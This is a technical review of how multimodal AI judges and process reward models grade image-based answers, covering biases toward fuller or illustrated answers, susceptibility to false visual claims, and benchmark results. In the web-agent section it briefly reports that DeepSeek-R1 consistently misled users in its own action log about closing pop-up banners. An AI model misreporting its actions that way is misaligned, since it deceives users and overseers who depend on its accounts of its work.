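The results for Llama-3.2-Vision show why both tests are needed. The model scored the correct solution higher on each of 22 science questions, but its grounding score was zero. An auditor who saw only the grounding score would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the image. The grounding score was zero partly because the test converts the model's scores to pass or fail at a fixed mark, so it misses any change that doesn't cross that mark.

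Across four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best results of the nine judges, with an average grounding score of 0.70 and a pass rate of 87% on the second test. GPT-4o had 0.43 and 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.20 and 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that judges do not ignore the image. Their conclusion is convincing for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but pass rates of 50% to 65% are not far above what guessing could achieve.

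### The preference for the fuller answer

If the image has so little influence on a judge, something in the text must be deciding the verdict. Zou and colleagues argue that it is informativeness, meaning how much an answer offers beyond the bare reply, such as explanations or background facts. They had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer regardless of whether it was correct. This divides the pairs into two groups:

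- informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the fuller answer − accuracy where they preferred the other one

The second group is meant to contain the pairs in which the fuller answer is wrong, though people may also prefer a plainer answer because it is clearer. The last column below averages the two accuracies, which gives the expected score if both groups were the same size.

| Judge, on MLLM-as-a-Judge | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the other answer | Bias | Average of the two |
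|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 59.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 53.9% |

For the first four judges, accuracy drops by 40.6 to 59.0 points, to well below chance, when the fuller answer is the wrong choice. GPT-4o picked the fuller answer on 85% of the pairs where people preferred it and on 74% of the pairs where they didn't, a difference of only about 12 points.

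The benchmark's usual accuracy figure doesn't show this because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs. Always choosing the fuller answer would therefore score slightly higher than any of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with a standard prompt. When they balanced these pairs with the rest, accuracy fell to around 55%.

A judge can have little bias and still grade poorly, since choosing answers at random would produce no bias. Phi-4-multimodal has the smallest bias in the table and also the lowest average.

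Preferring the fuller answer is not always a mistake. A judge that can't make out the image does best on this benchmark by always choosing the fuller answer. The usual judging prompt also encourages this preference, since it lists accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. The human annotators had the same criteria. But models often answer the question correctly themselves and then choose the wrong response, as in the park example, so the bias is a fault in judging and not just a result of misreading the image. Zou and colleagues give examples of this but don't count how often it happens.

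*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs made of a correct response and a copy with one visual detail changed, such as a colour or a number of objects. The reasoning in the copy stayed fluent. The judge had to score the original higher and also answer the underlying question itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs, and in more than half of those cases it had answered the question correctly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, misjudged 23.5%, and had answered correctly in 60% of those cases. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model saw the detail that changed, so these shares may somewhat overstate how often the judge saw the detail and still misjudged the pair. Both models are also small.

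The judges' accuracy was above 80% when Park and colleagues damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, but more than 10 points lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A benchmark whose wrong answers are also badly argued will therefore make a judge seem better at checking images than it is.

GPT-4o both labelled the answers and served as a judge, so its measured bias will be too high if it tends to label an answer informative because it prefers that answer. However, people who compared the same texts agreed with its labelling choice on 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench. The bias also appears in Gemini and Llama judges, which had no part in the labelling. Random labelling errors would make the measured bias smaller by mixing the two groups.

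### Why length doesn't explain it

Fuller answers are usually longer, and Lee and colleagues found that some VLM judges strongly prefer a wordier version of a response with the same meaning. Zou and colleagues therefore measured length bias in the same way as informativeness bias, by comparing judges' accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with their accuracy when people preferred the shorter one. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

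In a second test, GPT-4o padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information. The researchers kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by at most five words. On these pairs, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLaVA-1.6-34B had the largest reduction, from 60.2 to 36.7.

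Length therefore accounts for some of the bias, but less than half. The test may understate length's share, because padding makes an answer repetitive and a judge might reject it for that reason. Zou and colleagues call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias, but these results can't establish that. The results do show that telling a judge to ignore length, or matching the lengths of the answers, won't eliminate informativeness bias.

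### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference worked poorly as a remedy. GPT-4o became better at rejecting fuller answers that were wrong, but it also began to reject correct details because its own answer hadn't mentioned them. In one case, it marked down an answer for correctly describing where a sign stood.

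Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the reference from the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It corrects false statements and removes unsupported ones, with an explanation. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which covers every detail that either answer raised.
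3. It compares the two original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The first two steps take a single call to the model, so BIRCH roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in one test. These are GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Method | All pairs | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
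| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were largest for GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and small for the two older LLaVA models, which often can't interpret images accurately enough to correct the answers. Captioning the image first and giving the judge the caption made little difference, probably because a general caption tends to leave out the detail in dispute.

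BIRCH reduces the bias, but GPT-4o still chose the more informative answer on more than half of the pairs where people preferred the other. Sometimes the anchor is wrong. In one case, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but one answer gave 5.2 million and the anchor contained the same error. In another case, the anchor was accurate and the judge still chose the more informative answer.

### When the response contains a false description

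The first kind of failure happens because the judge reads the false claim before it checks the image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* tested how much a false claim affects what a model concludes from an image, though with solvers instead of judges. The researchers used 3,000 questions, split equally among charts, photographs of everyday scenes, and math problems presented as images. They inserted one false sentence about the image at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. For example, Kimi-VL correctly answered that a cap was black, but answered red when its reasoning began with the claim that the cap was red.

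The researchers tested ten open-weight models. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. A model "recovered" if it still answered correctly when the inserted sentence was false. For comparison, they also replaced the image with text that stated the same fact.

| Type of question | Correct after a neutral sentence | Recovered, with the image | Recovered, with text instead |
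|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 94% | 78% | 87% |

On everyday scenes, the models adopted the false claim 46% of the time. Recovery was no better on questions the model had answered with more than 99% confidence, so uncertainty about the image doesn't explain this. Recovery ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. Charts and mathematics were easier, perhaps because a false number often conflicts with other printed values, while a false detail in an everyday scene, such as the color of a cap, can be as plausible as the true one.

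The gap between image and text exists partly because the text states the colour outright, while the model has to find it in the picture. But the models had already shown that they could find it. They almost never questioned the false claim, even though they continued to attend to the image after reading it. Doubling the weight on image attention barely helped.

A judge's situation differs because the false claim comes from someone else's text and the judge is asked to check it. Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt raised recovery on everyday scenes from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL but lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. So a model that usually corrects a false claim in its own reasoning may still accept one in the prompt. If a judge starts by restating the solver's description, it also copies the false claim into its own reasoning, where most of these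 models are poor at correcting it.

The best direct evidence on judges comes from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen judges graded 180 answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. They saw each answer in three forms: without an explanation, with a short justification, and with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations and was not instructed to mislead.

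| What the judge saw, besides the image | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the increase in false acceptances. After seeing a plausible explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Generic filler text had no such effect, so the judges were responding to the content of the explanations.

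This differs from the text-only experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which written solutions helped judges overall. A judge can check the steps of a mathematical solution by reading them, but it has to look at an X-ray to check a sentence about what the X-ray shows.

The effect was strongest in the open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points when they saw an explanation. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with one, so the weakness isn't inevitable. The image still mattered. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank for 11 of the judges, the judges' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell in nearly every condition.

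Training seems to help more than prompting. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, but also led some to reject true statements. Training InternVL3.5-8B on examples of successful checking raised its recovery across all three types of question from 61% to 88%. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank a correct response first, one with a false visual detail second, and one with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning last. Training on about 3,000 sets of examples reduced its error rate on pairs that differed only in a visual detail from 23.5% to 14.3%.

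### Screen recordings of web agents

Images can even seem to make a judge worse. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people submitted tasks for two AI agents to carry out on real websites, then voted for the better agent or a tie. GPT-4o judged the same pairs for 25 of these tasks. It received a written log of each agent's goals and actions and an animated recording of the browser.

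GPT-4o agreed with the original voter 68% of the time when given both the log and the recording. Agreement rose to 79% with the log alone and fell to 48% with the recording alone, although the model reported more confidence in that last case. There were so few tasks that the 11-point gain from removing the recordings amounts to only two or three verdicts and could easily be chance. The original voter's verdicts are also an uncertain standard, since the majority vote of a new group of people matched them on only 63% of the tasks. Most of those disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

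The agent writes the log itself, so the log wouldn't be a safe substitute for the recording even if agreement were higher. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, consistently misled users about whether it had closed pop-up banners. A judge that reads only the log has no independent way to catch this.

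## Marking the steps of a visual reasoning chain

A step in a solution to an image problem can fail because the solver misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but reasons badly from it. In the bar-chart example, the solver misreads bars of 40 and 25 as 45 and 30, then subtracts those wrong values correctly.

As with inherited errors in written mathematics, a marker could reasonably pass or fail that subtraction. The marker can trace an error in written mathematics back through the text, but the text after a misreading is internally consistent, so the marker has to check the numbers against the picture.

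A low score is ambiguous for a similar reason. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding the Score* that a marker may reject a step because the reasoning is bad or because the marker itself misread the image. In their example of the opposite failure, a trained marker rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that the figure doesn't contain.

### VisualProcessBench

The usual test for this task is VisualProcessBench, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VisualPRM*. It has 2,866 solutions to problems from MathVerse, MathVision, DynaMath and WeMath, which contain mathematics problems with figures, and from MMMU, which covers a range of university subjects. Four models wrote the solutions, which average 9.4 steps. The marker has to judge every step, even those after an error, because newer solvers sometimes correct their own mistakes.

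Annotators saw the image, the question and the reference answer. They labelled 16,585 of the 26,950 steps as correct (62%), 7,691 as incorrect (29%) and 2,674 as neutral (10%). A neutral step involves no reasoning or adds no information.

Most markers return only "correct" or "incorrect", so researchers must decide how to treat the neutral steps. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts them as correct, which raises the share of correct steps to 71%. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out, which makes the share 68%.

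The labels are probably less reliable than Hard2Verify's. Thirteen people labelled the whole set in three days, about 73 solutions per person per day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than seven minutes per solution, while Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes. But the problems are much easier, annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, and the researchers reviewed about a tenth of the work. Still, Kuang and colleagues had to set aside some faulty labels when they reread a small sample.

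### Scores and blind guessing

Papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. A marker that labels every step correct scores about 41, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 48. A marker that flags steps at random, as often as errors occur, scores 50, the most a marker can expect without looking at the steps.

| Marker | Type | Score published | Macro F1 |
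|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General model | March 2025 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General model | March 2025 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General model | November 2025 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General model | March 2026 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | March 2026 | 67.1 |
| VisualPRM-8B | Process reward model | March 2025 | 62.0 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | Process reward model | November 2025 | 61.7 |
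| EVPV-PRM | Process reward model | March 2026 | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | Process reward model | 2026 | 69.2 |

GPT-4o scores only about ten points above blind guessing, and the best marker scores 19 points above guessing. The general models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do. GPT-4o also wrote 30% of the solutions, so it is partly marking its own work, which models tend to do badly.

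Small gaps between papers mean little here. VisualPRM scores 62.0 in the table, but Kuang and colleagues got 55.9 when they ran it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 60.5 in one paper and 57.2 in another. Most recently, in October 2026, Qiao and colleagues reported 62.2 for their method and 59.8 for a standard process reward model. They average the scores differently, so their figures don't belong in the table.

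Small models can mark steps well if they are trained to. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters marked about as well as GPT-4o, though its training data included no advanced mathematics. The best marker in the table, VRPRM, has 8 billion parameters. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained it to reason once about the whole solution and then give a one-token verdict on each step. Without that reasoning, its score falls from 69.2 to 65.5.

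Before training, the model scored only 42.5 in the same format, roughly what it would get by passing every step. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from the model learning to reject steps at all, rather than from reading images better.

All these markers judge written steps. Some newer solvers also crop the image, draw on it or sketch as they reason. *Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images* (ICML 2026) notes that existing multimodal process reward models can't judge whether those operations were right.

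### Fifty-seven misjudged steps

Kuang and colleagues checked a random sample of VisualPRM's mistakes on the benchmark by hand. After they removed faulty labels, 57 misjudged steps remained.

| What VisualPRM did | Steps |
|---|---|
| Passed a false description of the image | 20 |
| Gave a low score to a sound first step | 19 |
| Passed a wrong formula or fact | 8 |
| Gave a low score to a sound last step | 6 |
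| Other | 4 |

The 20 missed perception errors are the largest group, but the biases at the first and last steps together account for 25 mistakes. Those 25 are false rejections, which a marker could still make even if it perceived every image correctly.

The sample covers only one marker, and it is small enough that the true share of missed perception errors could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%. The number of first-step mistakes also depends on the rule for neutral steps. A first step often just restates the question, so a researcher who left neutral steps out would count fewer of these rejections as errors.

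Misreading the image is also the most common mistake solvers make on this benchmark. Wang, Guan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify every incorrect step by cause, and people reviewed some of its classifications. Misreadings were much more common than errors in logic, calculation or knowledge.

### How rollout labels produce the biases

VisualPRM's habits at the first and last step probably come from its training labels. Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Gao and colleagues generated theirs with rollouts. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it 16 times, and counted how many attempts reached the reference answer. The step counts as correct if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

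- probability that the step gets the label "correct" = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

A step's label measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, rather than whether the step itself is right. If the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, a sound first step is labeled "incorrect" 72% of the time. If the model misreads the figure in a question with four answer options and every continuation ends in a guess, each continuation has a 25% chance of success, and the misread step is labeled "correct" 99% of the time.

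A marker trained on such labels can learn that the opening steps of hard-looking problems tend to be wrong, even when they only restate the question. The last step leaves nothing to continue, so its label depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference. The marker is then predicting whether the answer is right, and if its confidence is low, it may give the last step a low score after giving every earlier step a high one. Kuang and colleagues suggest that rollouts cause both biases, but they didn't test this by training the same marker on different labels.

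The rule of one success in 16 also makes the labels lenient. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a later version of the training set, with 3.17 million steps, and found that only 3.57% were labelled "incorrect". In VisualProcessBench, people marked 29% of the steps wrong, though the problems and solvers there are different. Many of the steps labelled correct in the training set had led to the right answer in only a few of 16 attempts. When the researchers trained a marker on a tenth of the data, choosing solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rested on many successes, it did as well as one trained on all of it.

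Wang, Gao and colleagues tried requiring more successes before counting a step as right, but got a worse marker. A stricter threshold mislabels more sound steps on hard problems as errors. Chen, Yue and colleagues instead trained only on the labels they could trust. They counted steps with at most 2 successes out of 16 as wrong and steps with at least 12 as right, and left out the rest.

The labels also depend on which model finishes the solutions. Qiao and colleagues split a marker's error into two parts. Let r be the marker's score for a step, q₁ the chance of success for the model that produced the training labels, and q₂ the chance for the solver whose work is now under review:

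- r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first part is ordinary prediction error, and the second remains even if the marker has learned its labels perfectly. Strong models often produce the labels and weaker solvers often write the solutions, so q₁ tends to be higher than q₂ and the marker scores steps too highly. Qiao and colleagues saw this overestimate with a 2-billion-parameter solver, especially on unfamiliar problems. They reduce it by training several markers and giving more weight to those that explain held-out rollouts well and to those that give lower scores. This correction is sensible for predicting whether the solver will succeed, but the score still doesn't show whether the step is correct.

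### Asking an open question about the image

Kuang and colleagues' own marker, TIM-PRM, is designed to keep a false description from influencing the check. If a step claims that a graph is a parabola, the question "Is this a parabola?" would suggest the answer, so TIM-PRM uses "What is the shape of the graph?" instead.

For each step, the marker first plans what to check. If it is uncertain about a detail in the image, it sends an open-ended question to a second model, which is given the image but not the solution. It then compares the reply with the step and grades the step correct, neutral or incorrect. One step gave 571 as the total of a product's sales in four stores, read from a heatmap. The marker requested the four values, received 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirmed the total. For the bar chart, it would request the heights of the bars, and the reply should be 40 and 25.

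The researchers trained TIM-PRM on about 13,000 solutions, keeping only those where a larger model's verdicts agreed with the rollout labels. Because wrong steps were rare, they gave solutions with errors ten times the weight.

The measured gain depends on the size of the marker and on the task:

| Marker | Macro F1, every step | F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 51.1 | 6.0 |
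| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |

This work raised the larger model's score on the main measure by 0.6 points. It helped much more with locating the first wrong step, though the score there was still low, at 26.4.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the questions, because Kuang and colleagues report no version without them. The larger marker asked a question on only about a fifth of the steps, and equally often on right and wrong steps. For the smaller marker, the extra weight on errors by itself raised macro F1 from 56.7 to 60.3. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter model that answers the questions with a 30-billion-parameter one added less than two points, and an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 30-billion one. Kuang and colleagues call this a consistent scaling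 law, but three results that don't rise steadily with model size can't support that claim.

The method takes more compute and time than an ordinary process reward model, because the marker writes out a plan and an analysis for each step and sometimes has to wait for another model's output. It fails when both models misread the image. It also has no special tool for errors in calculation or logic, and Kuang and colleagues suggest adding code to handle them.

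### Checking a list of visual premises

Wang, Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid questioning the image again and again. Their method, explicit visual premise verification, reads the image once and uses the result for every step:

1. The solver states, next to each step, the visual fact that the step relies on, or "null" if there is none. Together these facts form a checklist.
2. A separate model, the extractor, lists the relevant facts in the image: numbers, relations such as parallel lines, and how the parts fit together. It gives each fact a confidence.
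3. A program matches each claim on the checklist with the extracted facts and gives it a support score from 0 to 1.
4. The geometric mean of the support scores becomes a reliability score r for the whole solution. One unsupported claim is enough to bring r close to zero.
5. A marker scores each step from −1 to 1, and the method shrinks the scores of the steps that rely on the image:

- adjusted score = marker's score ÷ (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

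A visual step's adjusted score is close to its original score when r is near 1 and close to zero when r is near 0. A step that rests on an unreliable premise therefore gets a neutral score instead of being rejected.

The matching can accept misread values, as the bar chart shows. A number counts as supported if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed value. The claim that the shorter bar is 30 fails because the extracted value, 25, is 17% lower. But the claim that the taller bar is 45 passes because the extracted value, 40, is only 11% lower. The solver that misread only the taller bar and answered 20 would therefore still get a high reliability score.

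On VisualProcessBench, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 from 67.1 to 68.6, Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.7 points. EVPV-PRM, the marker the researchers trained, scored 67.5 with the extracted facts and 62.1 without them.

Those gains probably come from the facts rather than the adjustment in the last step. The paper counts a step as correct when its score is above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number can't change that verdict. The judges also received the extracted facts in their prompt, which can change a verdict. However, the paper reports that the score shifts by up to 0.7 points depending on the adjustment's setting, which its formulas don't explain. The adjustment can still matter when the scores are used to rank whole solutions. When EVPV-PRM picked the best of eight solutions by InternVL2.5-38B, average accuracy on six benchmarks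 was 58.3%, compared with 54.1% when VisualPRM picked.

EVPV-PRM's accuracy depends heavily on its extractor. People compared the extractor's output with the images for 534 problems and found that 82% of the extracted facts were right, but only 74% of the relations. The extractor found 92% of the facts that the solutions needed. Bad facts can do more harm than none. When the researchers scrambled the facts, EVPV-PRM's score fell to 59.8, and under the most severe deletions it fell to 35.8, lower than it would have scored by marking every step correct.

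The solver can also leave a premise off the checklist. In an audit of 1,780 steps, solvers omitted 5.9% of the visual premises they should have declared, and the smallest solver omitted 10.6%. Because r covers the whole solution, one misread label weakens the scores of other steps where the solver read the image correctly.

The main advantage is that the extractor runs only once per question, however many solutions there are to mark. At TIM-PRM's rate of about 0.21 questions per step, marking eight solutions of average length would take about 16 extra calls.

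### Separate judges for separate faults

VERDICT, from Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), uses separate judges for the two kinds of failure. A visual judge scores whether the image supports the step, a logical judge scores whether the step follows from the earlier ones, and a contextual judge scores whether it stays on the question. Each gives a score from 0 to 1 without seeing the others' scores. As the solver writes, it proposes three versions of the next step, and the judges decide which one to keep.

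Sinha and colleagues argue that a plain average hides disagreement. They let each judge move part of the way towards the other two:

- adjusted score = (average adjusted score of the other two judges + λ × own original score) ÷ (1 + λ)

A judge with a higher λ adjusts its score less. The visual judge has a λ of 1.5, the logical judge 1.0 and the contextual judge 0.8. These equations have one solution, which a program can calculate directly. The method accepts a step if the adjusted scores have a mean above 0.6 and differ from it by less than 0.1 on average.

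Suppose the solver misreads the bars, and the visual judge gives the step 0.3 while the other two judges give it 0.9 because it is coherent and relevant. The adjusted scores are about 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74. Their average of 0.66 is high enough, but the method rejects the step because the scores differ from that average by too much, 0.12 on average. Three scores of 0.7 would have passed because they agree.

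Sinha and colleagues measured how often the solver reached the right final answer, so their results can't be compared with scores on human step labels. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the solver, VERDICT raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing steps by the plain average of the same three judges gave 68.7%, and a majority vote gave 67.1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having three judges, and VERDICT's way of combining them adds 1.5 points over the plain average.

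Some of that last gain may come from giving the visual judge more weight. The adjustment changes the average unless all the judges have the same λ, although Sinha and colleagues state that it leaves the average unchanged. With their λ values, the adjusted average weights the original scores 40% visual, 32% logical and 28% contextual. When they swapped the visual and contextual judges' values on a test of spatial reasoning, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 57.3%, below the 58.3% achieved with the plain average.

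The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, an earlier version from May 2026, reported a gain of 22.2 points on one benchmark, while the August version reports 5.0. Most of the difference is in the unaided solver, whose accuracy on that benchmark rose from 49.3% to 74.3% between versions. Accuracy also depends on the thresholds. Nearly switching off the requirement for a high average score raised accuracy on the spatial test from 59.0% to 68.7%, but the original setting worked best on the other five benchmarks.

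VERDICT needs no training, but it takes 3.8 times as long as the solver alone. Disagreement is also a fairly weak sign of error, separating wrong chains of reasoning from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The method can't help when all three judges are confidently wrong, which may be common because the judges are the same model as the solver with different prompts. If the solver read the bars as 45 and 30, the visual judge may well read them the same way.

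## Grading diagrams and complete multimodal solutions

A step marker checks one claim about an image at a time. More often, a judge gives a complete response a single verdict or score, so it has to check the use of the image, the reasoning and the answer together. The response may also include its own pictures, such as a sketch the solver drew while working, or consist only of a drawing.

Judges grade diagrams and complete multimodal solutions much less accurately than they match a final answer to a reference. In *M3Exam* (2026), three judges that had the reference answer agreed with human labels on 95% to 100% of sampled answers, whether the question concerned text, images or PDF files. When judges choose between complete visual solutions without a reference, Gemini 3 Pro is right about 80% of the time, and several other judges are barely more accurate than guessing.

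### Pairs of visual solutions

Those figures come from the reasoning part of Hu and colleagues' Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs of solutions to visual problems, including spatial puzzles and questions about several images at once. GPT, o3 and Gemini models wrote the solutions. Some solutions came from agents that could run code and edit images, so they contain intermediate pictures as well as text.

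The human labels don't record which solution people liked more. Three annotators read each solution that had the right answer and judged whether its reasoning contained major errors. If all three found none, the solution could serve as the better half of a pair. The worse half was one of two kinds:

- In 324 pairs, it reached the right answer through reasoning that all three annotators considered seriously flawed.
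- In 676 pairs, it gave reasoning but reached a wrong answer.

In the chart example, the solver that misread both bars and still answered 15 would belong to the first kind, and the one that answered 20 would belong to the second. The benchmark excludes solutions on which the annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about borderline reasoning.

The table compares each judge's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on pairs of images generated from a text prompt.

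| Judge | Generated images | Visual reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 51.9% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 53.0% | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 56.6% | −7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 57.5% | −5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 66.6% | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 70.2% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 79.5% | +5.1 |

Reasoning is harder for the weaker judges, but GPT-5 does about equally well on both tasks, and reasoning is Gemini 3 Pro's best of the benchmark's four tasks. GPT-4o's 51.9% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier multimodal models, which seems right for reasoning.

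The last column is more useful for comparing judges than for comparing tasks. Before people labelled the image pairs, the researchers removed those on which nearly all of nine judges agreed, which lowers scores on that task. They describe no such filter for the reasoning pairs, and requiring unanimous labels probably made those pairs easier. Gemini 3 Pro also had an advantage because it wrote none of the solutions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged some of their own.

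In the published breakdown by pair type, only the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was clearly better at catching wrong answers than at catching bad reasoning behind right ones. Averaged over all the pairs of each kind, it chose correctly on 82% of the wrong-answer pairs and 74% of the flawed-reasoning pairs, compared with 71% and 69% for GPT-5 and 67% on both for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers should be easier to catch, because the judge can solve the problem and compare. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by about 12 points on wrong answers and 5 on flawed reasoning, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from being able to answer the questions itself.

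The judges don't seem to rely on recognising the stronger solver. On reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro was 1 point more accurate and GPT-5 was 2 points more accurate when the two solutions came from different models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate when both came from the same model. On the image tasks, the leading judges were roughly 5 to 13 points more accurate when the outputs came from different models.

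Having each judge grade nine times and taking the majority vote raised the average across the four tasks by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini judges, and did not raise it for Qwen3-VL.

Even an imperfect judge can help pick the best of several attempts. When GPT-5 chose among eight solutions by GPT-4o in a knockout tournament, accuracy on EMMA, a visual reasoning benchmark, rose from 32% to 45%. Across seven judges, scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 correlated at more than 0.8 with the results of this kind of selection. *Omni-RewardBench* (2026), which tests more than 20 models as judges, reports that its scores correlate with later performance at 0.94 on familiar kinds of data and 0.72 on unfamiliar ones.

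### The preference for responses with images

In 297 of the reasoning pairs, one solution contains images and the other only text. Judges tend to choose the one with images, even when it is worse. The figures below combine the two kinds of pair, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Accuracy when the better solution has images | Accuracy when the better solution is text only | Gap |
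|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 18.3% | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 52.9% | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.1% | 42.7% | 0.4 |

Hu and colleagues summarise the gap as 27.7 to 49.3 points, but that range covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have much larger gaps. The paper's figure of 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro matches the gap on the flawed-reasoning pairs alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has almost no bias, contrary to the paper's claim that all judges have a strong one, but only because it does badly on both groups.

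GPT-4o chose the solution with images on 81% of the pairs where that solution was better and, excluding pairs it called ties, on 82% of the pairs where that solution was worse. Its choices therefore can't be used to tell which solution was sound. GPT-5's choices did depend on quality, with corresponding figures of 88% and 61%, but it still chose the solution with images on most of the pairs where the text solution was right.

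This resembles informativeness bias, because a solution with a sketch appears to show more work. But here it can't be a matter of taste, because the text solution has the right answer and sound reasoning, while the one with the sketch has a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning.

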